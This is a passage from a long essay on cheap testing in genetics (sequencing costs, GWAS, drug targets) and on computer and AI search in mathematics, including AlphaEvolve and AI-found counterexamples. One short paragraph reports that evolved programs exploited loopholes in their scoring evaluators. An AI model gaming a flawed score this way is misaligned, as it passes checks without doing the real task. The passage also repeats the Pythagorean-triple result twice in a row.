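| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $11.9 million |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $3.0 million |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | $810,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,000 |

That is a 180,000-fold fall, compared with the 1,200-fold fall that Moore's law would have given. The fall was steepest after the centres switched to a new kind of machine around January 2008. In October 2026 the sequencing-machine maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome", but its figure may leave out costs that NHGRI counts, such as labour and overheads.

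NHGRI's figures also leave out the cost of finding variants in the raw data and working out what they mean, so the famous curve tracks only the cost of execution.

Cheap sequencing quickly helped researchers find the causes of single-gene diseases. Nearly all affected relatives carry the faulty gene and almost no unaffected ones do, so sequencing a few people can be enough to find it. Researchers first showed this in 2010 by sequencing only the protein-coding parts of the genome. Sequencing tumours also revealed nearly 300 genes that drive cancer.

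However, the cheaper machines were worse at detecting large rearrangements because they read DNA in short pieces. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality genome from machines that read long pieces at about $20,000.

### Chips for common diseases

Common diseases such as type 2 diabetes involve many genetic variants with weak effects, and finding them requires studying thousands of people. At July 2007 prices, sequencing 17,000 people would have cost about $150 billion. Geneticists instead used a *genotyping chip*, which reads only selected positions where people's DNA commonly differs.

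A chip can skip most of the genome because people get their DNA in blocks, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together. The HapMap project charted these blocks in several populations and published its results in 2005. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, a million well-chosen variants are enough for neighbours to correlate above 0.95, and the variants in between add little information.

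Bioprocess Online's *New Affymetrix Microarray Set Genotypes More Than 500,000 SNPs* (2005) reported that the chip maker Affymetrix had launched a set in September 2005 that read 500,000 variants for under a quarter of a cent each. That comes to at most $1,250 per person. *Empirical vs Bayesian approach for estimating haplotypes from genotypes of unrelated individuals* soon put the price at $500 to $1,000. At that price, geneticists could test 17,000 people for about the cost of sequencing one or two. Chips that read nearly two million variants now cost about $50 per sample, and Johns Hopkins' *We Offer the Full Line of Illumina Genotyping Arrays* lists a 1.2-million-variant chip at $107.

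### When experts chose the genes

Before chips, researchers had to pay to read each variant separately, so they picked a few genes that seemed biologically likely to matter. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with a short version of this gene were more prone to depression after stressful events. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

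Most such findings did not replicate reliably. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) examined 166 reported links between a variant and a disease, each studied at least three times, and found that only six replicated consistently. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001) pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that the first report often suggested a stronger effect than later ones. Researchers still kept testing genes, and by 2013 they had tested almost 200 for links to depression, with what *The Genetics of Major Depression* calls "few robust findings".

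Geneticists tested the 18 most-studied depression genes in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The serotonin transporter gene showed no clear effect, whether or not people had experienced stressful events. In a simulation where half the diagnoses were assigned at random, samples of this size could still detect effects big enough to show up in a study of 1,000 people. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of the earlier findings, that big studies measure depression too crudely.

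The small samples would have misled even researchers with good judgment. Suppose a variant raises the odds of depression by 10% per copy, which is a large effect for depression. A study of 345 people, the median sample in one review of candidate-gene work, would have about a 10% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. Variants with no effect pass that threshold 5% of the time, so a positive result only doubles the odds that the variant matters. If one in 100 of the variants the experts chose did matter, only about one in 50 of their positive findings would be correct.

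Cheap, exhaustive testing beat expert choice here, although it also had far larger samples and much stricter standards of proof. The large retest is the fairest evidence against the experts' judgment, because it tested the genes they had chosen in the same large samples and with a lenient threshold.

### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome without any theory of which ones matter. Researchers collect DNA from people with and without a disease, or from people whose height or blood pressure they have measured. They run each sample on a chip, discard unreliable readings, and use the block structure to fill in variants the chip did not read.

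They then fit a separate regression for each variant. For height it is

height = *a* + *b* × *g* + adjustments + error

where *g* is the number of copies of the variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *b* is the average difference in height per copy. For a disease, the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of having it, and e^*b* is the *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 1.1 means that each copy raises the odds by 10%.

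Researchers usually adjust for age, sex and ancestry. Ancestry matters because a variant may be common in a region where people are taller for other reasons, such as diet, and would then seem to affect height.

With a million tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and require a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to Risch and Merikangas.

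The million is an estimate of how many independent tests the genome contains, since variants in the same block are not independent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* derives it from HapMap's finding that, in people of European descent, testing all the common variants in 500,000 letters of DNA amounts to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about three billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which gives 900,000 tests. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, shuffled real British data to see how often chance alone produced a strong result. Their threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ is equivalent to about 700,000 tests.

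Finally, researchers check the hits in a new group of people. This helps catch errors that a strict threshold cannot, such as a fault in how one laboratory processed its samples.

### Why small effects need huge samples

For a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the total needed for an 80% chance of passing 5 × 10⁻⁸ is roughly

*N* = 79 / [*p*(1 − *p*)*b*²]

where *p* is the variant's frequency and *b* the logarithm of the odds ratio. Because *b* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

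| Odds ratio per copy | People needed if the variant's frequency is 30% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.1 | 42,000 | 184,000 |
| 1.05 | 158,000 | 700,000 |
| 1.02 | 960,000 | 4.3 million |

The strongest signal in one large GWAS of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044. By this formula, detecting it reliably takes about 170,000 people. A single candidate-gene team could never have afforded a sample that large, but chips made it possible for dozens of teams to pool their samples, and a single chip reading per person can be used to study every variant and every trait.

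### From 24 signals to 12,111

In 2005, an early study of only 96 patients and 50 healthy people found a variant with a large effect on macular degeneration, an eye disease. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, with members from more than 50 British research groups, tested about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases against 3,000 shared controls. It found 24 places in the genome that were each strongly linked to one of the diseases.

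*The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, a history of the field, calls these results "distinctly double-edged". The method clearly worked, and other groups soon replicated most of the findings. But *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* notes that the study could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.7, and its results suggested that many weaker variants remained to be found.

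Larger studies found variants with strong statistical links to human traits, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand cite a 2019 count of more than 70,000. For height, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants. The table compares this study with earlier ones from *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* and *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

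| Height studies | People | Variants or regions found | Share of height variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three, combined | Over 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | Over 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | About 40% in Europeans |

Geneticists' productivity, measured in discoveries per 1,000 participants, doubled from about one in the first two rows to more than two in the last. But the average discovery in 2022 explained nearly 30 times less of the variation in height than the average discovery in the first studies.

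### Missing heritability

*Heritability* is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies put it at about 80% for height, but the 180 genomic regions linked to height by 2010 explained only 10% of the variation. Geneticists called this gap *missing heritability*.

Much of the missing heritability came from variants whose individual effects were too small to reach the significance threshold. When researchers estimated the combined effect of all common variants, whether or not each was significant, they could account for nearly half of the variation in height. Yengo and colleagues then identified enough individual variants to explain almost all of the common-variant contribution in Europeans. Rare variants, which genotyping chips mostly miss, probably explain much of the rest, and twin studies may overstate heritability somewhat.

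In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the *omnigenic* hypothesis to explain why so many variants are associated with a single disease. They suggested that a modest number of core genes affect the disease directly, but that genes in a cell influence one another so widely that almost any other gene active in the relevant tissue has a small effect too. Most of the heritability would then come from these peripheral genes.

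If they are right, ever-larger studies will eventually implicate much of the genome while adding little about how the disease works. The height variants fit this picture fairly well, since they fall in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. But they also cluster near genes that biologists already link to growth, so the list is still informative. Critics add that nobody has a clear test for which genes are core.

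### Prediction without an explanation

Researchers can use GWAS results without understanding the biology behind them. A *polygenic score* is the sum, over many variants, of each variant's estimated effect times the number of copies a person carries. Doctors could use such scores to find people at high risk of heart disease, for example, and treat them earlier.

The scores are less accurate in populations other than the one they were developed in. The score from the 2022 height study explains about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10–20% among people of other ancestries. Most participants in these studies have been European, and the variants in a score are often markers that sit near the causal variant. A marker that accompanies the causal variant in Europeans may do so less often in other populations. Knowing the causal variants would therefore help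 make the scores more accurate across ancestries.

### Finding the gene behind a variant

Finding those variants and learning what they do are both slow. More than 80% of GWAS associations lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. The variants responsible for these associations probably affect when and where a gene is active, and that gene isn't necessarily the nearest one.

The best-known example is a group of variants inside a gene called *FTO*. In 2007, researchers found that people with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kilograms more on average than people with none. *FTO* itself seemed responsible, especially after experiments showed that mice without it were lean. But in 2014, another group showed that this stretch of DNA makes physical contact with a different gene, *IRX3*, about half a million letters away, and mice without *IRX3* were also lean.

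A year later Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues traced the effect to a single changed letter. The change stops a protein from attaching to the DNA and holding back *IRX3* and its neighbour *IRX5*. Both genes then become more active in developing fat cells, which store more energy and burn less. When the researchers corrected the letter in a carrier's cells, the cells went back to burning energy. Biologists still debate how much of the effect on weight comes from fat cells and how much from the brain.

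This took eight years for one of the strongest signals in obesity research. Meanwhile, the drugs that changed obesity treatment came from research on a gut hormone.

Geneticists now try to study thousands of variants at once. Statistical fine-mapping estimates the probability that each variant in a block is the causal one. In reporter assays, researchers put thousands of DNA fragments into cells and measure which versions switch on a test gene. They also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to silence many suspect regions across a large batch of cells, then check which genes changed activity in each cell. AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predict these effects from the DNA sequence alone.

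These methods all speed up the slow step, but each is an imperfect proxy in its own way. A fragment may behave differently outside its normal place in the genome, and a cell line in a dish may not be the cell type that matters in the disease.

The database Open Targets assigns genes on a large scale using a machine-learning score that combines evidence such as distance and gene activity. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) applied this score to a large diabetes study. A single gene got more than half of the total score at only 27% of the places the study had identified.

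This backlog differs from the one GlaxoSmithKline faced with its antibacterial screens because most GWAS hits are real. Faster work on their mechanisms should therefore make at least some of them useful.

### Genes as a guide to drug targets

One way to use a genetic finding is to study people born with other mutations in the same gene, to see how changing its activity affects health. In 2003 researchers traced very high cholesterol in some French families to mutations that make the protein PCSK9 overactive. Helen Hobbs, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues then studied people with mutations that disable the gene for this protein. About 2.6% of the Black participants in a long-running American study had one disabled copy. Their LDL cholesterol was 28% lower than that of other Black participants, and they had 88% less coronary heart disease.

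This was close to an ideal test of a drug target, because it showed how having less PCSK9 throughout life affects people. Regulators approved two antibodies that block the protein in 2015. But the discovery owed little to cheap mass testing. The researchers studied unusual families, then sequenced one gene in a few thousand people because they had a good reason to examine it. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls the success an outlier.

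Minikel and colleagues examined whether genetic support predicts drug approval, using 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if variants in or near the target's gene had a known link to the same disease or a very similar one. Among pairings that entered human trials, supported ones were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to end in an approved drug. The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from single-gene diseases.

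About 10% of drug programmes that enter trials succeed, so a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of roughly 24% with genetic support and 9% without. If getting a candidate to its first trial costs $100 million, as in Scannell and colleagues' model, pre-trial spending per approved drug would be about $1.1 billion without genetic support and about $400 million with it. Genetic support helps most in Phases II and III, where AI has so far shown little sign of improving success rates.

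Minikel and colleagues found that weak and recently discovered associations predicted a drug's success about as well as strong and early ones, although the omnigenic hypothesis might suggest that variants with weak effects make poor guides to drug targets. A natural variant may change a gene's activity only slightly even when a drug can change it a lot. For instance, common variants near the gene that statins act on affect cholesterol only modestly.

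There are good reasons not to treat the 2.6 as a forecast. Most of the genetic support was found after companies had started work on the drug, so the ratio describes targets chosen for other reasons. The score that assigns variants to genes was also trained on already-known genes, which may favour well-studied targets. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases. According to *ct-validation*, an open tool for repeating such analyses, the 2.6 estimate is hard to reproduce because it relies on proprietary data.

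The ratio also applies only to targets that had already reached human trials. A target picked straight from a list of GWAS hits is much less likely to succeed, as the figures for type 2 diabetes show.

| Source of the diabetes gene | Genes | Targets of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-gene forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| GWAS before 2020, with no single-gene evidence | 217 | 1 (0.5%) |
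| GWAS since 2020 | 645 | 2 (0.3%) |

Researchers have had very little time to develop drugs based on the most recently identified genes, but the older GWAS list did not lead to many more. Choosing which of hundreds of real associations to pursue still takes judgment, or a cheap experiment that can replace it.

Companies have tried only about 1% of the genetically supported pairings in human trials, partly because it takes years to get from a genetic finding to a trial. Drugs that did start from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial and 21 years to be approved. At that pace, association studies could not have contributed much to the recovery in drug approvals after 2010, and a drug based on one of the Wellcome Trust signals of 2007 would reach patients in about 2028.

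## Computer search for counterexamples and constructions in mathematics

A mathematician can often confirm a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim, in minutes, whereas biologists needed eight years to trace how the best-known obesity variant works. Many constructions, which are objects that beat a known record, such as a denser arrangement of spheres, can be confirmed just as quickly. The test measures exactly what the mathematician wants to know, so its predictive validity is 1, and a search can check billions of candidates without producing false positives.

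### Four fifth powers

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least four fourth powers to add up to a fourth power, at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power, and so on. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in a paper two sentences long. Their computer, a CDC 6600, had found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a pencil can check it:

14,348,907 + 4,182,119,424 + 16,105,100,000 + 41,615,795,893 = 61,917,364,224

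The program searched directly, trying sets of four numbers, adding their fifth powers and checking whether the total was itself a fifth power. There are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, but most can be ruled out with a little arithmetic. Since *n*⁵ − *n* is always a multiple of 30, the sum of the four numbers must differ from the fifth number by a multiple of 30. In the solution with 144, the four numbers add up to 354, which is 144 + 210.

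Euler's claim about fourth powers lasted two decades longer. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, and there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose three numbers below 422,481. Noam Elkies found a larger counterexample by using the theory of elliptic curves to work out where solutions might lie. Roger Frye then found the smallest one with a computer search that relied on Elkies's ideas.

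### Where brute force runs out

Some counterexamples are too large for any search to find. In 1897 Franz Mertens made a conjecture about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, where each counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. He conjectured that for every *n* above 1, the total for such numbers up to *n* is smaller in size than √*n*. The conjecture is false, but computers have checked every *n* up to 10¹⁶ without finding an exception.

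Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nevertheless disproved the conjecture in 1985, using a formula that expresses the running total, divided by √*n*, as a sum of waves. They calculated the frequencies of 2,000 waves to about 100 digits and used a computer to search for a point where the largest ones nearly line up. They thereby proved that the total sometimes exceeds 1.06 times √*n*, but did not find a specific *n* where it does. Two years later, János Pintz showed that a counterexample exists below a number with about 10⁶⁴ digits.

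Other searches settle a question without explaining the answer. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that one can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that one cannot do so for the numbers up to 7,825.

In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first half of that result is a construction, which a laptop can check quickly. For the second half, they had to rule out all 2^7,825 colourings. Their program split the problem into about a million cases and ran for two days on 800 processors. The resulting proof takes up 200 terabytes. A separate program can check it, so the answer is not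 in doubt, but the proof does not explain why the colouring breaks down at 7,825 rather than at another number.

### Learning where to look

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. There are 2¹⁷¹ ways to link 19 points, far too many to try. Graph theorists had used software to look for counterexamples since the 1980s, according to *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024). In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, Wagner (2021) added a neural network that learns from its own attempts.

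The network takes the 171 possible links one at a time and outputs a probability of including each. A program randomly includes or omits each link according to that probability, then scores the finished graph. After generating many graphs, it keeps only the highest-scoring ones, adjusts the network to make the choices that produced them more likely, and repeats the process. The network has no information about the problem except the scores, so Wagner could move to a new conjecture just by changing the scoring function.

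One conjecture held that in any connected graph with *n* points, the largest eigenvalue and the matching number add up to at least √(*n* − 1) + 1, or 5.24 for 19 points. The largest eigenvalue tends to be higher when the graph has more links. The matching number is the most links one can pick without any two sharing a point. After about 5,000 rounds, which took a few hours on an ordinary PC, Wagner's program found a 19-point graph whose sum was 5.16.

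In the counterexample, two hubs each link to one shared middle point, and each hub also links to eight outer points of its own. Every link touches a hub, so the matching number is 2, and the largest eigenvalue is √10, or about 3.16. Dragan Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture, but with a graph of 600 points.

Wagner ran the program for days on a second conjecture, using graphs with 30 points, and it never found a counterexample. But its best graphs all had a long path and a cluster near the middle, so Wagner built larger graphs of that general shape and found a counterexample with 203 points. None of the conjectures Wagner refuted was among the field's most famous.

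### Searching among programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches for a program that builds a mathematical object rather than for the object itself. Many good objects can be described by short programs, so the search has fewer dead ends.

The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes variations on them. The evaluator scores each variation, the best are kept, and the cycle repeats. Language models often write plausible nonsense, but this does little harm because the evaluator filters it out.

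FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, no three of which lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third on their line, so checking the new set takes only about 131,000 look-ups.

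AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code instead of 10 to 20 lines, and needs thousands of suggestions from the language model instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used it to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore set off millions of trials that each take little computation.

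Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system, tested on more than 50 open problems, matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was in the kissing problem, which involves finding the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that such gains matter much. He counts 13 improved problems and notes that mathematicians have proved only that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at most 868. The earlier lower bound of 592 came from work on symmetry and optimisation methods, which Davis suspects will be more fruitful. Another prominent result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but these are multiplications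 of complex numbers, each of which takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, Davis puts the count between 50 and 144.

Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures too. It again matched the best known result on most problems and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a weak language model many times, for a few dollars in total, but the weak model could not find the best constructions on a harder problem.

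AlphaEvolve still always did much better when its user knew the problem well. In one experiment, it had to build small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and without hints it stalled. When the researchers told it only that a particular smaller size was possible, it immediately started to find better sets and eventually reached that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

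Programs also exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by checking only selected points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them. The score that guides a search can therefore be a flawed proxy even when the final check is exact.

### The unit distance problem

Until May 2026, mathematicians could still regard most of these results as minor. Eighty years earlier, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2*n* pairs, but a finer grid does better. In a large grid with one-unit spacing, most points have 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into one unit, which gives about 8*n* pairs.

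Other distances give a larger multiple of *n*, but the multiple grows slowly. Erdős's grids give about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from shrinking to zero.

OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model, which it had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems, had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0.

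Erdős's grid is also a number system, the Gaussian integers, whose members have the form *a* + *b*i. The model replaced it with a sequence of increasingly large number systems. Their members form grids in increasingly high dimensions, which the construction projects onto the plane. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Roughly speaking, a number system of size *f* gives *n* = *A*^*f* points, and each point has about *B*^*f* others at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are fixed numbers above 1. Since *B*^*f* equals *n*^(log *B*/log *A*), the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like *n*^(1 + log *B*/log *A*). The difficulty is keeping *B* above 1 as the systems grow, which existing number theory made possible.

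In the simplified version, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, *n* would need more than 10³⁶ digits before *n*^δ reached 2, so no computer could have found the arrangement by placing points and counting distances. The model instead searched among ideas for a proof, and people had to read the result to check it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

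Experts had missed the construction partly because almost everyone believed Erdős was right. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, had thought a little about the problem but never about disproving it. Sawin adds that the natural first step, picking one larger number system and letting the grid grow, gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time the nine spent studying the proof, if anyone had had a reason to assemble such a group.

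OpenAI did not need such a reason, because it could try its model on a list of problems without anyone risking months of work on an unpopular idea. Experts' shared expectations had also misdirected the search for depression genes. However, OpenAI did not say how many problems were on its list, and Wood warns that one success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand the subject better. They have learned that deep number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. But the construction introduced no powerful new geometric tools of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Sawin tried to extend the idea to two related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

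### A counterexample that fits in a tweet

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. It held that if such a map always keeps nearby points apart, it keeps all points apart, and another polynomial map can undo it. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

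- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the others are almost as easy to check. A longer calculation confirms that the map keeps nearby points apart. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) gave a computer-checked version, dated the next day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

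Brute force would probably never have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Tao (2026) calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that about 1,300 separate quantities have to cancel, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients.

In an explanation published two days after the announcement, Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. If the factors change only slightly, though, it is still clear which root belongs to which factor, so nearby pairs give different cubics. The remaining step is to fit this into three dimensions, which Tao can do by calculation, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

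Other mathematicians built on the map just as quickly. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates an infinite family of similar maps to July 20 and a geometric explanation to July 23. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) uses Alpöge's map to refute a related conjecture. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985, derives essentially the same map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), using elementary mathematics and the simplest choice at each step. However, he already knew the map when he began this derivation and took the form of one component from it.

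### How far search reaches

These refutations followed decades of little progress by experts, so discovery clearly sped up on some questions. Many of the 2026 results were also negative. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that there are non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite groups cannot approximate in a certain sense.

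The benefit is uneven across mathematics. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics had so far come from working through lists of problems. His own field, arithmetic geometry, is organised more around long programmes of theory than single problems, and AI had barely affected it by May 2026. AlphaEvolve suits a still narrower range of problems, because it needs a score that rises gradually as a candidate improves.

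Constructions also settle only one side of a question. Sawin's improvement shows that *n* points can have more than *n*^1.014 unit distances. The best upper bound is still about *n*^(4/3), from 1984, and lowering it would take an argument that covers every possible arrangement of points. After the disproof revived interest in the problem, Steven Senger released an unfinished attempt to lower the bound, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Most of the work dated from 2015 to 2021, when Senger got stuck.

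When Gowers first heard the news about Erdős's unit distance conjecture, he mistakenly believed that AI had proved it and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it, because a machine could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He still bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions could not be explained this way. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists long-standing problems resolved with AI's help by late November, including the Riemann hypothesis, which no search for examples could have proved.

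## Automated theorem proving: decades of slow gains, then a rapid rise

One counterexample can disprove a claim, but proving it takes a chain of logical steps that covers every case. Programs have searched for such chains since the 1950s. For most of that time, only specialists used them. Then, within about two years, they advanced from school competition problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

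### One rule and too many choices

In 1965 Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a rule that many later provers used. A prover that uses resolution stores each assumption as a clause, which is a list of claims joined by "or". When one clause contains a claim and another contains its denial, the prover cancels the two and joins the rest into a new clause. To prove a theorem, it adds the theorem's denial to the assumptions and searches for a contradiction.

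Three clauses are enough to prove that 12 is even:

1. *x* is not a multiple of 4, or *x* is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even.

The last clause negates the theorem. If *x* is 12, the first two clauses imply "12 is even", which contradicts the third. The theorem is therefore true.

Robinson proved that whenever a theorem follows from the assumptions, some sequence of these steps reaches a contradiction. That sequence is hard to find because every new clause can combine with all the earlier ones. If every pair of clauses produced one new clause, 10 clauses would grow to 55 after one round, 1,540 after two, 1.2 million after three and 700 billion after four. In practice, most pairs have nothing to cancel, so the growth is slower, but it still overwhelms any computer on a hard problem.

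Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. If a prover has 10 plausible choices at each step, there are 10^*d* possible sequences of *d* steps. The table gives the longest proof that a program would be guaranteed to find by trying every sequence.

| Plausible choices per step | With a trillion tries | With a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 steps | 18 steps |
| 5 | 17 steps | 25 steps |
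| 2 | 39 steps | 59 steps |

A computer a million times faster adds only six steps in the first row, while narrowing the choices from 10 to 2 adds 27 on the original computer. Deciding which steps to try takes judgment, which until recently programmers had to supply as hand-written rules.

### What computers proved before language models

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced the first famous computer-assisted proof, which showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours, according to the magazine Asterisk. They did not use a general prover. People had worked out which cases to check, and the computer executed the checks.

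General provers had their best-known success in 1996. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether a certain short list of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and proved that it was. The problem suited a machine because it involved a few short equations and no background theory. McCune had also built into EQP the fact that the order of terms in a sum does not matter, so the program did not have to derive rearrangements of the same equation.

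Computing had become many thousands of times cheaper since 1965, yet general provers had still solved no other problem as famous as the Robbins conjecture.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computation that referees, after years of work, said they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to produce a *formal proof*, in which a computer verifies every step down to the basic rules of logic. The project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

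A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its shared library, mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that mathematicians can use in new proofs. For years, though, writing a proof in Lean took far longer than writing it on paper. Writing proofs in Lean made mathematicians more certain of results they already had but did little to help them find new ones.

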